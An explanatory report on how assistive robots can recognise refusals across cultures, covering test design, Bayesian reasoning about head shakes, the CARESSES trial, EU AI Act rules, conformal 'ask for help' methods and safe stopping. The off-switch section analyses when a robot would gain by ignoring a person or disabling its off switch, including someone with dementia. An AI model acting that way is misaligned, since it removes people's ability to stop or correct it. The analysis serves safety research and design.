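Tests that compare cultures tend to lack voices and moving bodies. MC-SIGNS uses still pictures, TaarofBench uses written scenes, and Eo and Lim represented silence with three dots. LISTEN has real recordings but tests recognition of emotion, not intent. Even if a test included voices and movement, a single overall score would hide a failure on one culture. If one refusal in ten came from people who toss their heads back to say no, a model that missed all of those refusals could still recognise the other 90%.

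### A test with real refusals

A better test would need people who actually want or don't want what a robot is about to do. Researchers could recruit 100 adults in each of several places with contrasting conventions, such as Athens, Delhi, Osaka, Sofia and Tehran, along with people who have migrated between them. Local researchers should help design the sessions and run them in the participants' languages.

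Each participant would spend an hour in a furnished room with a robot that offers to do 20 things, such as throw out a leaflet, move their bag, put a blanket over their knees or wipe their forearm. Researchers would use a questionnaire completed beforehand to choose the offers so that about half are unwelcome. Before answering each offer, the participant would privately record whether they want it. A few offers should get worse after being accepted (the blanket turns out to be scratchy), so that some people who sincerely said yes withdraw it. Afterwards, participants would watch the recording and mark when they changed their minds. Their own reports would serve as the answer key, though some people will misremember or never have had a clear preference.

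The recordings should be uncut to preserve silences, glances and movements that aren't meant for the robot. A model would receive each recording as it unfolds and repeatedly choose whether to continue, ask or stop. Researchers should test the model with the transcript alone, with sound added, with video added, and with video but no sound, to measure what each modality contributes. People from the same community as those recorded, and people from elsewhere, should do the same task to show how much of the difficulty comes from unfamiliar conventions and how much from signals that nobody can interpret.

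The main result for each community g would be the rate of missed refusals:

M_g = refusals during which the model chose to continue ÷ all refusals in community g

A model could reach an M_g of zero by always stopping or by asking after every movement, so the results must also include how often it stopped a welcome action and how many questions it asked. The main figure should be the highest M_g of any community, because an average would hide a community where the robot regularly ignores people.

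Seventeen refusals would be far too few. To measure a missed-refusal rate of 5% to within 2 points either way, researchers need about 456 independent refusals per community. One person's refusals resemble each other, so they count for less. With ten refusals from each of 100 people and a correlation of 0.1 between refusals by the same person, the effective number is

1,000 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.1) ≈ 526

which is just enough. Recruiting more people would help more than asking each person to refuse more often.

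As in the drugstore, a human operator should control the robot and stop it at the first sign of reluctance whenever it is touching someone. The models would only process the recordings, so their mistakes would not affect participants, but the test also could not show what people do after a model ignores their first refusal.

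## Culture as evidence about one person

A test with 500 refusals from every community would still produce only averages, but a robot in a kitchen in Sofia has to interpret one person's head shake. The fact that she speaks Bulgarian is some evidence about what she means. Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a belief, can show how strong that evidence is.

### Calculating what a head shake means

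The rule starts with an estimate of how likely each possible explanation was before the observation, called its prior probability. It multiplies each prior by how often that explanation would produce the observation. An explanation's new probability is its product divided by the sum of all the products.

Suppose the robot asks whether to throw out a carton of milk, and the owner shakes her head. The numbers here are invented. Before she responds, there is a 70% chance that she will accept and a 30% chance that she will refuse. If she normally shakes her head to mean no, she does so 90% of the time when refusing and 2% of the time when accepting, perhaps in reaction to the smell. If she normally shakes it to mean yes, she does so 5% of the time when refusing and 80% of the time when accepting.

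In 1,000 such offers, a robot that is certain of the usual meaning should expect 270 shakes from refusals and 14 from acceptances. A shake would then mean refusal 270 times out of 284, or 95% of the time. If the robot is uncertain, it has to average over both repertoires. Where r is the probability that hers is reversed,

P(refusal | shake) = 0.3a ÷ (0.3a + 0.7b)

a = 0.9(1 − r) + 0.05r

b = 0.02(1 − r) + 0.8r

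Here a is the chance of a shake if she is refusing, and b is the chance of one if she is accepting.

| Chance that her repertoire is reversed (r) | Shakes from refusals, per 1,000 offers | Shakes from acceptances, per 1,000 offers | Probability that a shake is a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 270 | 14 | 95% |
| 10% | 245 | 69 | 78% |
| 50% | 143 | 287 | 33% |
| 100% | 15 | 560 | 3% |

A small doubt about the repertoire greatly weakens a head shake as evidence of refusal. At r = 10%, 56 of the 69 shakes from acceptances come from the one case in ten where the meaning is reversed, because people accept often and those with the reversed repertoire usually shake their heads when they do. At r = 50%, a shake raises the robot's estimated probability of refusal only from 30% to 33%, even though the robot detects the movement perfectly.

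Better vision would not help much. Suppose that, much like Morency and colleagues' 2005 system, the robot's head tracker detects 84% of shakes and reports a shake 5% of the time when there wasn't one. If the usual meaning is certain, a reported shake has an 83% chance of meaning refusal. With a flawless tracker but a 10% chance that the person uses the other repertoire, that falls to 78%. When the two repertoires are equally likely, it is 33% with either tracker.

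This holds only if reversal is a real possibility. If r is 1%, as it might be for a user in Boston, a flawless tracker gives 93%. The designer would then gain more by improving a poor tracker than by asking about gestures.

### Starting from the group

On its first day, the robot has no history with the owner from which to estimate r, but it can easily obtain her language setting and address. If these suggest that r is about 40%, a shake indicates refusal with 42% probability, so the robot should ask. A rough estimate is enough here, since any value between about 20% and 50% would leave serious doubt.

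Leaving culture out would in effect set r to zero and treat everyone as if they gestured like the designers, so it would not make the robot neutral. Such a default, like the American one in many of the models tested on MC-SIGNS, works worst for people whose gestures differ from it. These people have the most to gain from a rough estimate based on nationality or language.

### The CARESSES trial

The CARESSES project put this idea into practice in care for older people, using Pepper, a humanoid robot about four feet tall. The EU and a Japanese ministry funded the project, and the University of Genova coordinated it, according to Middlesex University's *Culturally competent robots could improve mental health and loneliness in older people* (2020).

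*The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021) describes how a robot moved from cultural assumptions to individual preferences. Researchers told the robot which culture a resident identified with, and it loaded an English, Indian or Japanese knowledge base. With an English resident, it might wave and bring up football or the Second World War. In the second week, it adjusted to what the resident had told it, trying other sports, for example, if they didn't like football.

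The robot also applied what it learned to related topics. If an English resident liked sumo wrestling, the robot raised its estimate that they would enjoy other aspects of Japanese culture. This can let the robot skip many questions, but it is still a group-level guess, and the resident may like sumo without being interested in other aspects of Japanese culture.

The trial compared this robot with a more generic version, which had no information about the resident's culture and might greet an English person with a bow. The generic robot also adapted to individual answers, but it didn't apply them to other topics. A third group had no robot. Residents with a robot had six sessions of up to three hours over two weeks. *The CARESSES study protocol* set a target of 45 residents, and 33 completed the trial: 15 who identified as English, 15 as Indian and three as Japanese.

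| Group | Residents | Emotional wellbeing, before and after (out of 100) | Perceived cultural competence, after one and two weeks (out of 28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culturally tailored robot | 12 | 83.0, 89.3 | 20.8, 22.4 |
| Generic robot | 11 | 74.2, 74.9 | 19.5, 21.3 |
| No robot | 10 | 82.8, 67.6 | – |

Emotional wellbeing changed significantly more favourably among residents with the tailored robot than among those with no robot (p = 0.019). The rise among those with the tailored robot was not significant by itself, although Middlesex University's press release describes the result as a significant improvement among users. Much of the difference came from a decline among residents without a robot. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that some of these residents may have been disappointed not to get one.

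Only the comparison between the tailored and generic robots bears on culture, and none of the differences the researchers report between the two was significant. They give p = 0.065 for total mental health, but one of their tables lists the same figures under the comparison with no robot. Residents rated the tailored robot as slightly more culturally competent. Papadopoulos and colleagues write that its ratings also improved more, but the averages rose by 1.6 points for the tailored robot and 1.8 for the generic one.

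The trial was too small to rule out a benefit from starting with a group estimate, and it didn't measure whether either robot interpreted residents' gestures correctly. Pepper stayed in one place and touched nobody, so the worst result of a wrong guess was a conversation about a topic that bored the resident, such as sumo. The trial shows that a robot can start with a group estimate and revise it for one person without obvious harm, at least when choosing conversation topics.

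### Where group estimates go wrong

The residents in the trial varied considerably within each culture. Nine of the 15 Indian residents were very or extremely religious, compared with one of the 15 English residents. Knowing a resident's culture would therefore have helped a robot guess how religious they were, but a robot that assumed every Indian resident was very religious would have been wrong about six of them.

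The Indian residents also lived in English care homes, and some had probably learned English conventions alongside Indian ones. For people with two repertoires, r is not fixed. A woman might shake her head for yes when talking to her sister and for no when talking to a delivery driver. The robot needs to know which repertoire she is using now, and the language she is speaking and the person she is facing may be better clues than her nationality, which is the same in both conversations.

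It is also hard to predict which repertoire she will use with a robot, and her behaviour may change as she gets used to it. If the robot misunderstands her a few times, she may exaggerate her movements or give up on gestures and speak. An estimate based on how Bulgarians gesture to one another would then be out of date because she had adapted to the robot.

Stereotyping is a separate objection, because it applies even to estimates that are accurate on average. The errors fall on people who are unlike their group, and they have to keep correcting the robot's assumptions about them. The harm is greater if the robot uses group membership to estimate what people want as well as what their signals mean. Suppose it has learned that people of the owner's age and background accept 95% of offers of help. With the same 10% doubt about her repertoire, the probability that her head shake means refusal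 would fall from 78% to 30%, even though she made the same movement, because other people like her tend to say yes.

A robot could follow a narrower rule. It may use knowledge of a group to become less sure of its interpretation, but it should not treat an apparent refusal as permission on that basis alone. In Sofia, it would respond to a head shake by asking what the user meant instead of treating it as a yes.

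### Guessing where someone comes from

Residents had stated their culture, so the CARESSES robot did not have to infer it. A robot that meets a visitor might try to infer the visitor's culture from their face, accent or surroundings. Any error in doing so would affect all its later inferences.

Vision-language models are easily misled by an object's surroundings. In *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists*, Irawan, Hanif and colleagues asked 14 model versions to name a dish, garment or musical instrument and its country of origin. Adding a small picture of another country's flag to the corner of the image lowered accuracy by up to 18.4%, while adding a landmark lowered it by up to 6.9%. Blending the misleading flag or landmark into the scene with an image generator lowered accuracy about twice as much on average as pasting it on top. Models with a reasoning mode were no harder to mislead.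 In one example, a Brazilian flag drew a model's attention away from a plate of adobo, a Filipino dish.

The test had no questions about people, but homes contain many such objects. A football scarf or a souvenir fridge magnet might lead a robot to infer the wrong country. Faces may have a similar effect even if the designer never asks the model to consider them. Irawan and colleagues cite earlier work in which the apparent ethnicity of a person in a picture improperly influenced models' predictions.

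Older models also recognised some places far better than others. Kadiyala, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Cultural Representation Disparities in Vision-Language Models*, showed models ordinary photographs from 211 countries. Without a list of options, the models named the right country 27.7% of the time overall, but 49.1% for South Asia and 11.1% for Central America. Group estimates based on such guesses would be least reliable for users from the regions that models recognise worst.

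A model that is given the right country may still misjudge what is appropriate there. *NORMVIZ* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 3,272 pairs of pictures that differ in one culturally relevant detail. The prompt named the country, and the model classified each picture as culturally significant, inappropriate or neutral. In one pair, a guest in Japan gives a plate decorated with either four fish or three. Only the plate with four fish is offensive, because the Japanese word for four sounds like the word for death.

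The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged both pictures correctly in 25.3% of pairs, and GPT-5.2 did so in 22.7%. Random guessing would get about 11% of pairs right. Replacing the pictures with written descriptions raised GPT-5.2 to 45.3%, so poor vision explains part of the failure, but it still got more than half of the pairs wrong. Yerukola and colleagues conclude that reasoning about norms is the harder problem.

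The scores probably exaggerate how often a model would offend someone. In 63.7% of pairs, the choice was between a custom that people follow and a neutral act, and a robot that confuses the two seldom does any harm. The benchmark also keeps only pairs on which most annotators from the country agreed, so it omits the disagreements within a country that a robot would meet in practice. Extra training on 64,000 synthetic images raised one small model's score from 14.9% to 27.7%, slightly above Gemini's, so some of this knowledge is fairly easy to add, although it is still knowledge about countries rather than about individuals.

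### Learning one person's repertoire

The most direct alternative is to ask the user. The robot should ask about signals rather than nationality, because it needs to interpret the signals. If it asks "When you shake your head, do you mean no?", the user may automatically say yes. "Show me how you would tell me no without speaking" is better because the user has to produce the gesture. If her answer lowers r from 10% to 1%, the probability that a shake means refusal rises from 78% to 93%.

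But people don't always know which gestures they use. Someone may demonstrate a head shake at setup and later refuse food by looking away. The answer also applies only to the person who gave it, so the robot must be able to tell her apart from her husband and guests.

A robot can also learn from what people say while they gesture. Suppose the owner shakes her head and says "yes, please". In the invented example, this combination is 40 times as likely if her repertoire is reversed (0.8 ÷ 0.02), so the odds of reversal rise from 1:9 to 40:9, a probability of 82%. A second such event raises the probability above 99%. If she instead shakes her head and says "no, leave it", the odds of reversal fall by a factor of 18, and the probability drops from 10% to 0.6%.

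These numbers overstate how quickly the robot would learn. English speakers sometimes shake their heads for emphasis while speaking, so the rate of shakes with a spoken yes may exceed 2% among people with the usual repertoire. If it were 20%, the first event would raise r to only 31%. The robot could give more weight to silent gestures that the person then explains, but collecting enough of them would take longer.

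Corrections are also valuable because they connect a gesture to what the person meant. But the robot gets a correction only after it has made a mistake, which may be acceptable with a carton but not with a razor. It also can't treat silence as proof that it was right, or it will become most confident about the people who correct it least. The owner may not have noticed that the milk was gone, or may have thought it wasn't worth mentioning, and someone with advanced dementia may be unable to complain.

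The third approach is to agree on signals at setup, such as a raised palm for "stop", much as scuba divers use agreed hand signals. The assistant then doesn't need to estimate r for those signals. CARESSES used its first session to teach residents how to use and communicate with the robot, and a few minutes of practice would fit into a similar introduction.

An agreed signal works only for people who remember it and can make it. A frightened person may fall back on habit, a visitor was not there when the signal was agreed, and someone whose arm is in a half-fitted sleeve can't raise that palm. The robot should therefore treat the signal as one way to stop it, not the only way. If a woman pulled her arm away and the robot carried on because she had not used the agreed gesture, the agreement would have made her less safe.

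The robot can combine these approaches. It can use a group estimate as a warning on the first day, replace most of that estimate within minutes using a demonstration, and then use speech to correct what the demonstration missed. It should keep some uncertainty even after months of consistent evidence, because people with two repertoires can switch between them, and a stroke or a new medicine can change how someone moves.

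### The EU AI Act

In the European Union, rules on emotion recognition may cover a robot that infers intent from a person's body. The AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one for "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" from biometric data, according to Bird & Bird's *What is an emotion recognition system under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*. Biometric data here means data obtained by technically processing someone's physical or behavioural characteristics, which probably includes measurements of head movement.

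*Recital 18 Emotion recognition system* (ai-act-law.eu), one of the explanatory passages that precede the law's articles, narrows this definition. It excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. It also excludes the mere detection of obvious expressions, gestures or movements, unless the system uses them to infer emotions.

A robot that only registers the head moving side to side is outside the definition. If it concludes that the owner doesn't want the milk thrown out, it has used data about her body to identify what she wants, which on a plain reading is an intention. One could reply that a head shake is a message she chose to send, like the word "no", and that understanding a message is different from inferring a hidden state. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* finds that the scope of the ban is not entirely straightforward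 to define.

The reply is more convincing for a simple rule that stops the robot whenever someone shakes their head than for a system that combines the shake with the person's tone, hesitation and past behaviour to estimate a 78% chance that they are refusing. The more careful design is therefore more likely to fall under the stricter rules, and a manufacturer should probably assume that it does.

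Excluding pain creates another awkward boundary in the definition. Expressions of pain and disgust are so alike that a robot could interpret the same camera data as either, but the definition covers the robot only if it interprets the expression as disgust.

The Act also bans systems that infer emotions at work and in education. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* emphasises that the ban mentions only emotions, but Freshfields, a law firm, reports that the European Commission reads it as covering intentions too. The Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* says that its guidelines are not binding and that the EU's Court of Justice makes the final interpretation.

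A care home is a workplace for its staff, so if the Commission is right, a robot that helps a nurse lift a resident could break the law by working out what the nurse's head shake means. The law exempts systems sold strictly for medical or safety reasons, which could plausibly cover a function that stops the lift. The exemption would be much harder to apply to a function that tells a manager which nurses seem reluctant to work with the robot. Residents are not at work, so the ban probably doesn't protect them in the same way.

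Recital 44 justifies the ban partly by doubts about the science, because the expression of emotion varies considerably across cultures and situations, and even within one person. The part that DATUREX GmbH (2024) reproduces also cites the imbalance of power at work and in education, and the risk of unfavourable treatment of individuals or whole groups. The scientific doubts apply equally in a private kitchen, which the ban does not cover.

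Guessing a user's culture from their face or voice raises a different legal problem, because the EU AI Act bans some kinds of biometric categorisation. *Sistemi UI za biometrično kategorizacijo in prepoznavanje čustev*, guidance from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, defines this as sorting people into categories based on biometric data, such as estimating an age group from a face. *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under the AI Act* lists race, political views, religion and sexual orientation among the traits the ban covers. Nationality is not on that list, but a system that decides from someone's face that they are Indian may well be inferring race. Asking people which culture they identify with, as CARESSES did, avoids this problem.

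In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed several obligations. As of December 2026, only the first two sets of rules in the table apply.

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on inferring emotions at work and in education, and on certain kinds of biometric categorisation |
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to tell people about emotion recognition or biometric categorisation |
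| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk systems in listed uses, which include emotion recognition |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products, with matching rules for machinery due by the same date |

The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirms the second date. According to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*, organisations must inform people by the time the system is first used on them, and doing so doesn't make a banned use lawful. The duty falls on "deployers", which excludes people who use a system privately, so a care home would have to tell its residents but the owner of a home robot would not have to tell dinner guests.

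The high-risk requirements also exempt later units of a model if the company sold the first unit before the relevant date and the design doesn't change significantly. A home robot launched in early 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years, although frequent updates to its AI might count as a significant change.

The same regulation may make it easier to find out whether a robot understands some groups worse than others. It allows companies, under strict safeguards, to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias when other data would not be enough. A manufacturer could use such data to check whether its robot misses more refusals from one ethnic group than from another, though this provision does not require anyone to run such checks.

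## Deciding when to act, ask or stop

A robot in Sofia that estimates a 33% chance of refusal still has to decide whether to throw the carton of milk away, ask again, or put it back. The best choice depends on both that probability and how bad each mistake would be.

### The cost of each mistake

Suppose asking has a loss of 1, because it takes the owner's time and attention. Throwing out milk she wanted to keep has a loss of 20, and putting back milk she wanted gone has a loss of 2, because she then has to deal with it herself. If p is the probability that she is refusing, the expected loss is 20p for throwing the milk away, 1 for asking and 2(1 − p) for putting it back.

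| Chance that her repertoire is reversed | Chance that her head shake is a refusal (p) | Throw away | Ask | Put back | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 19.0 | 1 | 0.1 | Put back |
| 10% | 78% | 15.6 | 1 | 0.4 | Put back |
| 50% | 33% | 6.7 | 1 | 1.3 | Ask |
| 95% | 5% | 1.0 | 1 | 1.9 | Throw away, narrowly |

The robot should throw the milk away only if p, the chance that her head shake means no, is below 5%, because 20p is then less than 1. It therefore needs to be about 95% sure that her nods and head shakes are reversed before it treats the shake as a yes. It needs much less certainty to treat the shake as a no, because putting the carton back is the best choice as long as the chance of reversal is below about 32%.

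The threshold for acting is the harm of asking divided by the harm of acting against a refusal, so it changes with the task. If moving a carton to the wrong shelf does twice as much harm as asking, the robot can go ahead whenever p, the probability that the person is refusing, is below 50%. If shaving off a man's beard against his will does 1,000 times as much harm as asking, p must be below 0.1%, and no nod or shake is that reliable. Some people would object to putting a number on the harm of unwanted touch. They could treat it as unlimited, so the robot would never touch anyone on the strength of an ambiguous gesture.

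### Whether the answer helps

These figures assume that the owner's answer reliably shows what she wants. Suppose the robot asks, "Shall I throw it away?" and she says "yes". If 95% of people who want the milk gone say yes, and only 2% of those who want to keep it do, the chance that she wants to keep it falls from 33% to 1%, and the robot can act. But some people say yes regardless of what they want. If 40% of those who want to keep the milk say yes, the chance falls only to 17%, well above the threshold.

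In the second case the question was a waste of time, because the robot should put the carton back whether she says yes or no. Even after a yes, putting it back has an average loss of 1.7, compared with 3.5 for throwing it away. A question is worth asking only if some possible answer would change what the robot does. With these losses, a yes would change the robot's action only if no more than about 10% of people who are refusing would say yes.

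Repeating the question may do little to lower the chance of refusal, because whatever led someone to say yes the first time, such as politeness or poor hearing, is still there the second time. If 95% of the reluctant people who said yes say it again, along with 98% of the willing ones, the chance stays at 17%. If each answer were independent evidence, a second yes would lower it to 8% and a third to 4%. Being asked twice may also suggest to the owner that her first answer was wrong.

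The robot can ask an open question, such as "What should I do with this milk?" A "yes" doesn't answer this question, so the robot can tell when a reply hasn't revealed what the user wants. However, some users lack the speech or memory to answer one.

A robot can make its question easier to answer by showing the options. It could hold a carton near the fridge, then near the bin, and watch where the user points or looks. The user may pick whichever option came last or is closest, so the robot should vary the order when it has to ask again on another day.

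Waiting does almost no harm when the object is a carton of milk, and it gives the user time to add "no, the other one". It is only useful if the robot keeps watching. If the user is still silent when the wait ends, that does not count as permission.

The robot can also take a small step that it can undo, such as putting the carton down beside the bin. Suppose 80% of people who want to keep the milk object to this, and 2% of the others do. If nobody objects, the chance that the person wants to keep the milk falls from 33% to 9%. Combined with the unreliable yes, the lack of objection would lower it to 4% if the two signals were independent, but people who are too polite to say no are probably also slow to object. The robot can leave the carton there until someone comments. Small steps work less well when the task involves touching a person, because even a brief touch can't be undone, but a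 robot can still bring a washcloth into view and stop well short of the face.

### Robots that ask for help

So far the robot has had a trustworthy probability to work with. Real models are often overconfident, and most of those tested on SafeGesture almost never chose to verify what a gesture meant. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for deciding when a model's confidence is high enough, by checking it against cases with known answers. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, were the first to use it for robots that plan with language models. Their system, KnowNo, works as follows:

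1. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option y a probability f(y).
3. In a set of N calibration cases, people have already marked the right option. Each case gets the score 1 − f(right option), which is high when the model gave the right option a low probability.
4. To allow an error rate of ε, the system sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call this score q.
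5. In a new case, the system keeps every option for which f(y) ≥ 1 − q. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the person to choose.

With 400 calibration cases and a 5% error rate, q is the 381st-lowest score. If that score is 0.9, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 10%. It would ask about the milk if the model gave "throw away" 67% and "put back" 33%, but not if the probabilities were 96% and 4%.

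The set of remaining options then contains the right one at least 95% of the time, on average, provided that new cases resemble the calibration cases. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poor. Ren and colleagues tested the method with a robot in an office kitchen, using deliberately ambiguous requests such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when one bowl was plastic and the other metal. With a target of 85%, the robot chose the right plan 87% of the time and asked for help in 67% of cases. Without help, it chose the right plan 62% of the time. A worse model keeps the guarantee but has to ask for help more often. GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the last options on the list whatever they were, also reached 87% in a test without the physical robot, but it needed help in 86% of cases.

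*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops KnowNo's assumption that the robot can carry out whatever plan it chooses. The robot generates several possible movements, predicts the result of each, and describes it in words. A vision-language model then picks the results that match the instruction, or "none of the above". After calibration, the robot acts if one movement remains, asks a question if several do, and requests human intervention if only "none of the above" is left. This improved performance by 30% in ambiguous situations compared with methods that rely on the model's confidence. The method also separates doubt about what the user wants from doubt about whether the robot can do it, which call for different help. For example, asking a woman which sleeve she wants to put on first is useless if the robot can't get either sleeve over her elbow.

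Both systems start from an instruction in words, and a robot that interprets gestures would need calibration cases that include gestures. Ren and colleagues suggest collecting such cases in the user's own home. Labelling 400 simple cases took them about an hour and a half, but few owners would want to act out 400 requests.

The guarantee, they acknowledge, also depends on the person answering correctly. If the right option is in the set 95% of the time, the robot asks in 67% of cases, and one answer in ten is wrong, the success rate could fall to about 88%. It could be much lower for users who say yes to everything.

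### An average can hide a failing group

A manufacturer could truthfully advertise that its robot reads users correctly 95% of the time even if the rate was 60% for a tenth of them and 98.9% for the rest. In 1,000 interactions spread evenly across users, the robot would misread the smaller group in 40 of 100 interactions and everyone else in about 10 of 900.

No method can fully solve this by giving each individual the same guarantee. *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization* (2026) cites proofs that, without assumptions about the data, an exact guarantee for every possible case requires uselessly large sets. For a robot with a short list of options, this would mean keeping them all and always asking. A guarantee for each of a few named groups is achievable:

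P(right option is in the set | person belongs to group g) ≥ 1 − ε

The simplest way to achieve it is to calibrate each group separately, which takes more data. *CompCPZ* (2026) does this for different families of robot action instead of groups of people, and gives a sufficient number of cases for each family:

n ≥ (1 ÷ 2ρ²) × ln(2L ÷ β)

Here L is the number of families, ρ is the margin of error and β is the chance of exceeding it. For five communities, a margin of 5 percentage points and a 5% chance of exceeding it, the formula gives about 1,060 cases per community. This bound is cautious, so fewer cases might be enough. Recruiting people whose gestures the developers don't already know is probably harder than labelling the recordings.

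The robot must also identify which group a person belongs to. Grouping people by how they demonstrated "no" at setup would be more useful than grouping them by nationality, and the robot would not have to guess their origins from their faces.

Refusals also need their own guarantee. If 30% of responses are refusals, a system could interpret every acceptance correctly, miss one refusal in six, and still be right 95% of the time overall. Conformal prediction counts each error equally, so a designer who cares more about refusals has to calibrate them separately and choose a stricter error rate for riskier acts.

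### A reason to accept being stopped

Calibration governs when a robot asks, but a robot also has to let people stop it. An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a robot's goal is to satisfy a person's wishes without fully knowing them. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applies this model to switching a robot off. The robot can go ahead in a way that prevents the person from stopping it, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to either let it continue or switch it off.

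With the milk, count correctly throwing it away as +2, wrongly throwing it away as −20, and leaving it as 0. If the chance of refusal is 33%, going ahead is worth −5.3 on average and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth +1.3, because the owner stops the robot whenever it would have made a mistake. More generally, if u is the value of the act to her,

E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0)

The left side is the average result if the robot lets the person decide, assuming she always knows and does what she wants. The right side is the best the robot can do alone. The two sides are equal when the robot is certain whether u is positive, so it has a reason to leave the decision to her only when it is uncertain.

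This reason weakens if people make mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains that a robot has less incentive to let a person switch it off when it is very sure what they want and regards them as irrational. If it is too unsure, it defers so often that it is of little use. In the milk example, a robot that is 96% sure the owner wants the carton gone would gain by ignoring her if it thought she chose wrongly more than 29% of the time. A robot might well judge someone with dementia to be wrong that often, and that person may have the most trouble objecting in any other way.

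*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds a step in which the person signals a preference and the robot uses the signal to estimate what they want. If the person is fully rational, the robot never disables its off switch. If they are only partly rational, the robot will leave the switch enabled only if it is uncertain about what they want, and it may disable the switch even then.

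A more serious problem for gestures is that the robot's model of the signals may be wrong. For example, a Greek woman may toss her head back to refuse, and the robot may interpret this as an emphatic nod. If it assumes that people make this movement 40 times as often when accepting as when refusing, one toss lowers its estimated probability that she is refusing from 33% to about 1%, and a second lowers it to 0.03%. Even if the robot is designed to stop when she refuses, each repeated refusal increases its confidence that she wants it to continue.

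It helps if the robot is uncertain what the signal means. If it allows a 10% chance that the toss means the opposite, its estimate stays above 5% however many times she tosses her head. With the penalties used in the milk example, it would keep asking instead of acting. But this works only for alternatives the designers thought of. If the model leaves out eyebrow movements, the robot can't learn anything from a raised eyebrow. The user therefore needs a way to stop the robot that works even when it misinterprets her.

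### Treating any possible refusal as a stop

A designer could avoid most of these calculations by making the robot stop at any possible refusal, such as a head shake, a head toss, a raised palm, a turned face, a sharp breath or an arm pulling away. The robot would then work out the meaning after stopping.

This rule has several advantages when the robot is touching someone. A needless pause usually wastes a few seconds, while continuing could mean using force on an unwilling person. The rule also protects people whose gestures the robot doesn't know, because the robot doesn't have to decide which convention they follow. A small, fast detector can apply it, which matters when a large model takes several seconds to interpret a clip. People who find that small signals work also have less reason to shout or push.

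Stopping too often can amount to neglect, even if the robot never forces anything on anyone. Suppose a robot feeding a woman detects a possible refusal before one in five of the spoonfuls she wants. On average, she would get four spoonfuls before the first stop. If every stop ended the meal, she would go hungry, and the robot would log that she had refused. People who turn their heads a lot, have tremors or respond slowly would be fed, washed and given water least.

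A robot that takes every polite refusal at face value would leave some Iranian guests without the tea they wanted. But if a robot in a busy house handled 200 objects a day, detected a possible objection to one in ten, and asked about each, it would ask 20 extra questions a day. People would probably start saying yes without listening, and the robot would learn less from the questions that matter.

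The rule is sound for touch and for acts that the robot can't undo, as long as the stop is temporary. After stopping, the robot can wait, show the spoon again or offer something else, but it should limit how often it does so. If someone keeps turning down food, water or medicine, the robot should tell a carer instead of persisting or just recording the refusal. For cartons and cushions, the ordinary calculation of expected loss is enough.

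### Stopping safely

Stopping immediately is sometimes the most dangerous choice. If a woman says "no" when a robot has lifted her halfway out of a chair, letting go would drop her and freezing would leave her suspended. The robot should lower her back into the seat. Before lifting her weight off the chair, it should also pause and check again that she wants to stand, because this is the last point at which stopping is easy.

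Cutting the power is a standard emergency stop for a fixed industrial arm. But a two-legged humanoid needs power to balance. Cutting it could cause a fall more dangerous than the original hazard, according to Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*. Prather and Keller (2025) report that the humanoids in one database average 163 cm and 66 kg. Their *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, written for a study group of the engineering association IEEE, warns that a failing robot could trap a toddler or an older person underneath it.

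The interaction chapter of their report calls for several levels of stop, from cutting the power at once to moving back to a safe position. ISO 10218-1:2025, an international standard for industrial robots, already includes requirements for emergency, protective and normal stops, according to iTeh's *Robotics — Safety requirements*. The consultancy IBF Solutions explains that a normal stop should be safe, for example by not releasing the load unintentionally. Preventing such a release matters even more when the robot is holding a person.

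The user also has to be able to reach the stop control. Pressing a button on the robot's body means reaching towards a machine that may be moving dangerously, and some people can't do that. Prather and Keller suggest that new kinds of remote stop may be necessary. A care home could put one on the bed rail or wheelchair, within reach of the hand the person uses best. An agreed gesture or word is a useful addition, but it works only if the user can produce it and the robot recognises it.

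When neither the robot nor the user can resolve the doubt, a person can take over. Most humanoid applications are specialised and often require remote operation, according to an industry release, *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026). But remote supervisors have limited time. If each robot calls six times an hour and each call takes a minute, one supervisor could handle at most ten robots, and only by taking no breaks and never receiving two calls at once. Prather and Keller warn that an overloaded supervisor can introduce new hazards. The robot also needs a safe position to wait in. It should send the supervisor the last few seconds of video and sound along with its own conclusion, because a supervisor who sees only the conclusion may approve a misreading.

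### Standards for humanoids

Standards could turn some of this into obligations, but most of the relevant ones are unfinished. The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) describes a review of five international standards on the safety of humanoids and legged robots, none of which had been published when the review was done.

One of these standards covers self-balancing industrial robots, which may become unstable without power. According to the abstract from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, it excludes robots in homes and other non-industrial settings. Another, the revised ISO 13482, covers service robots in personal and professional use and is in its final approval phase. ISO says it addresses the conditions for physical contact between people and robots. Warehouse robots, by contrast, stay safe mainly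 by keeping away from people. An interviewee in Tech Briefs points out that this is hard for a machine whose purpose is to touch things.

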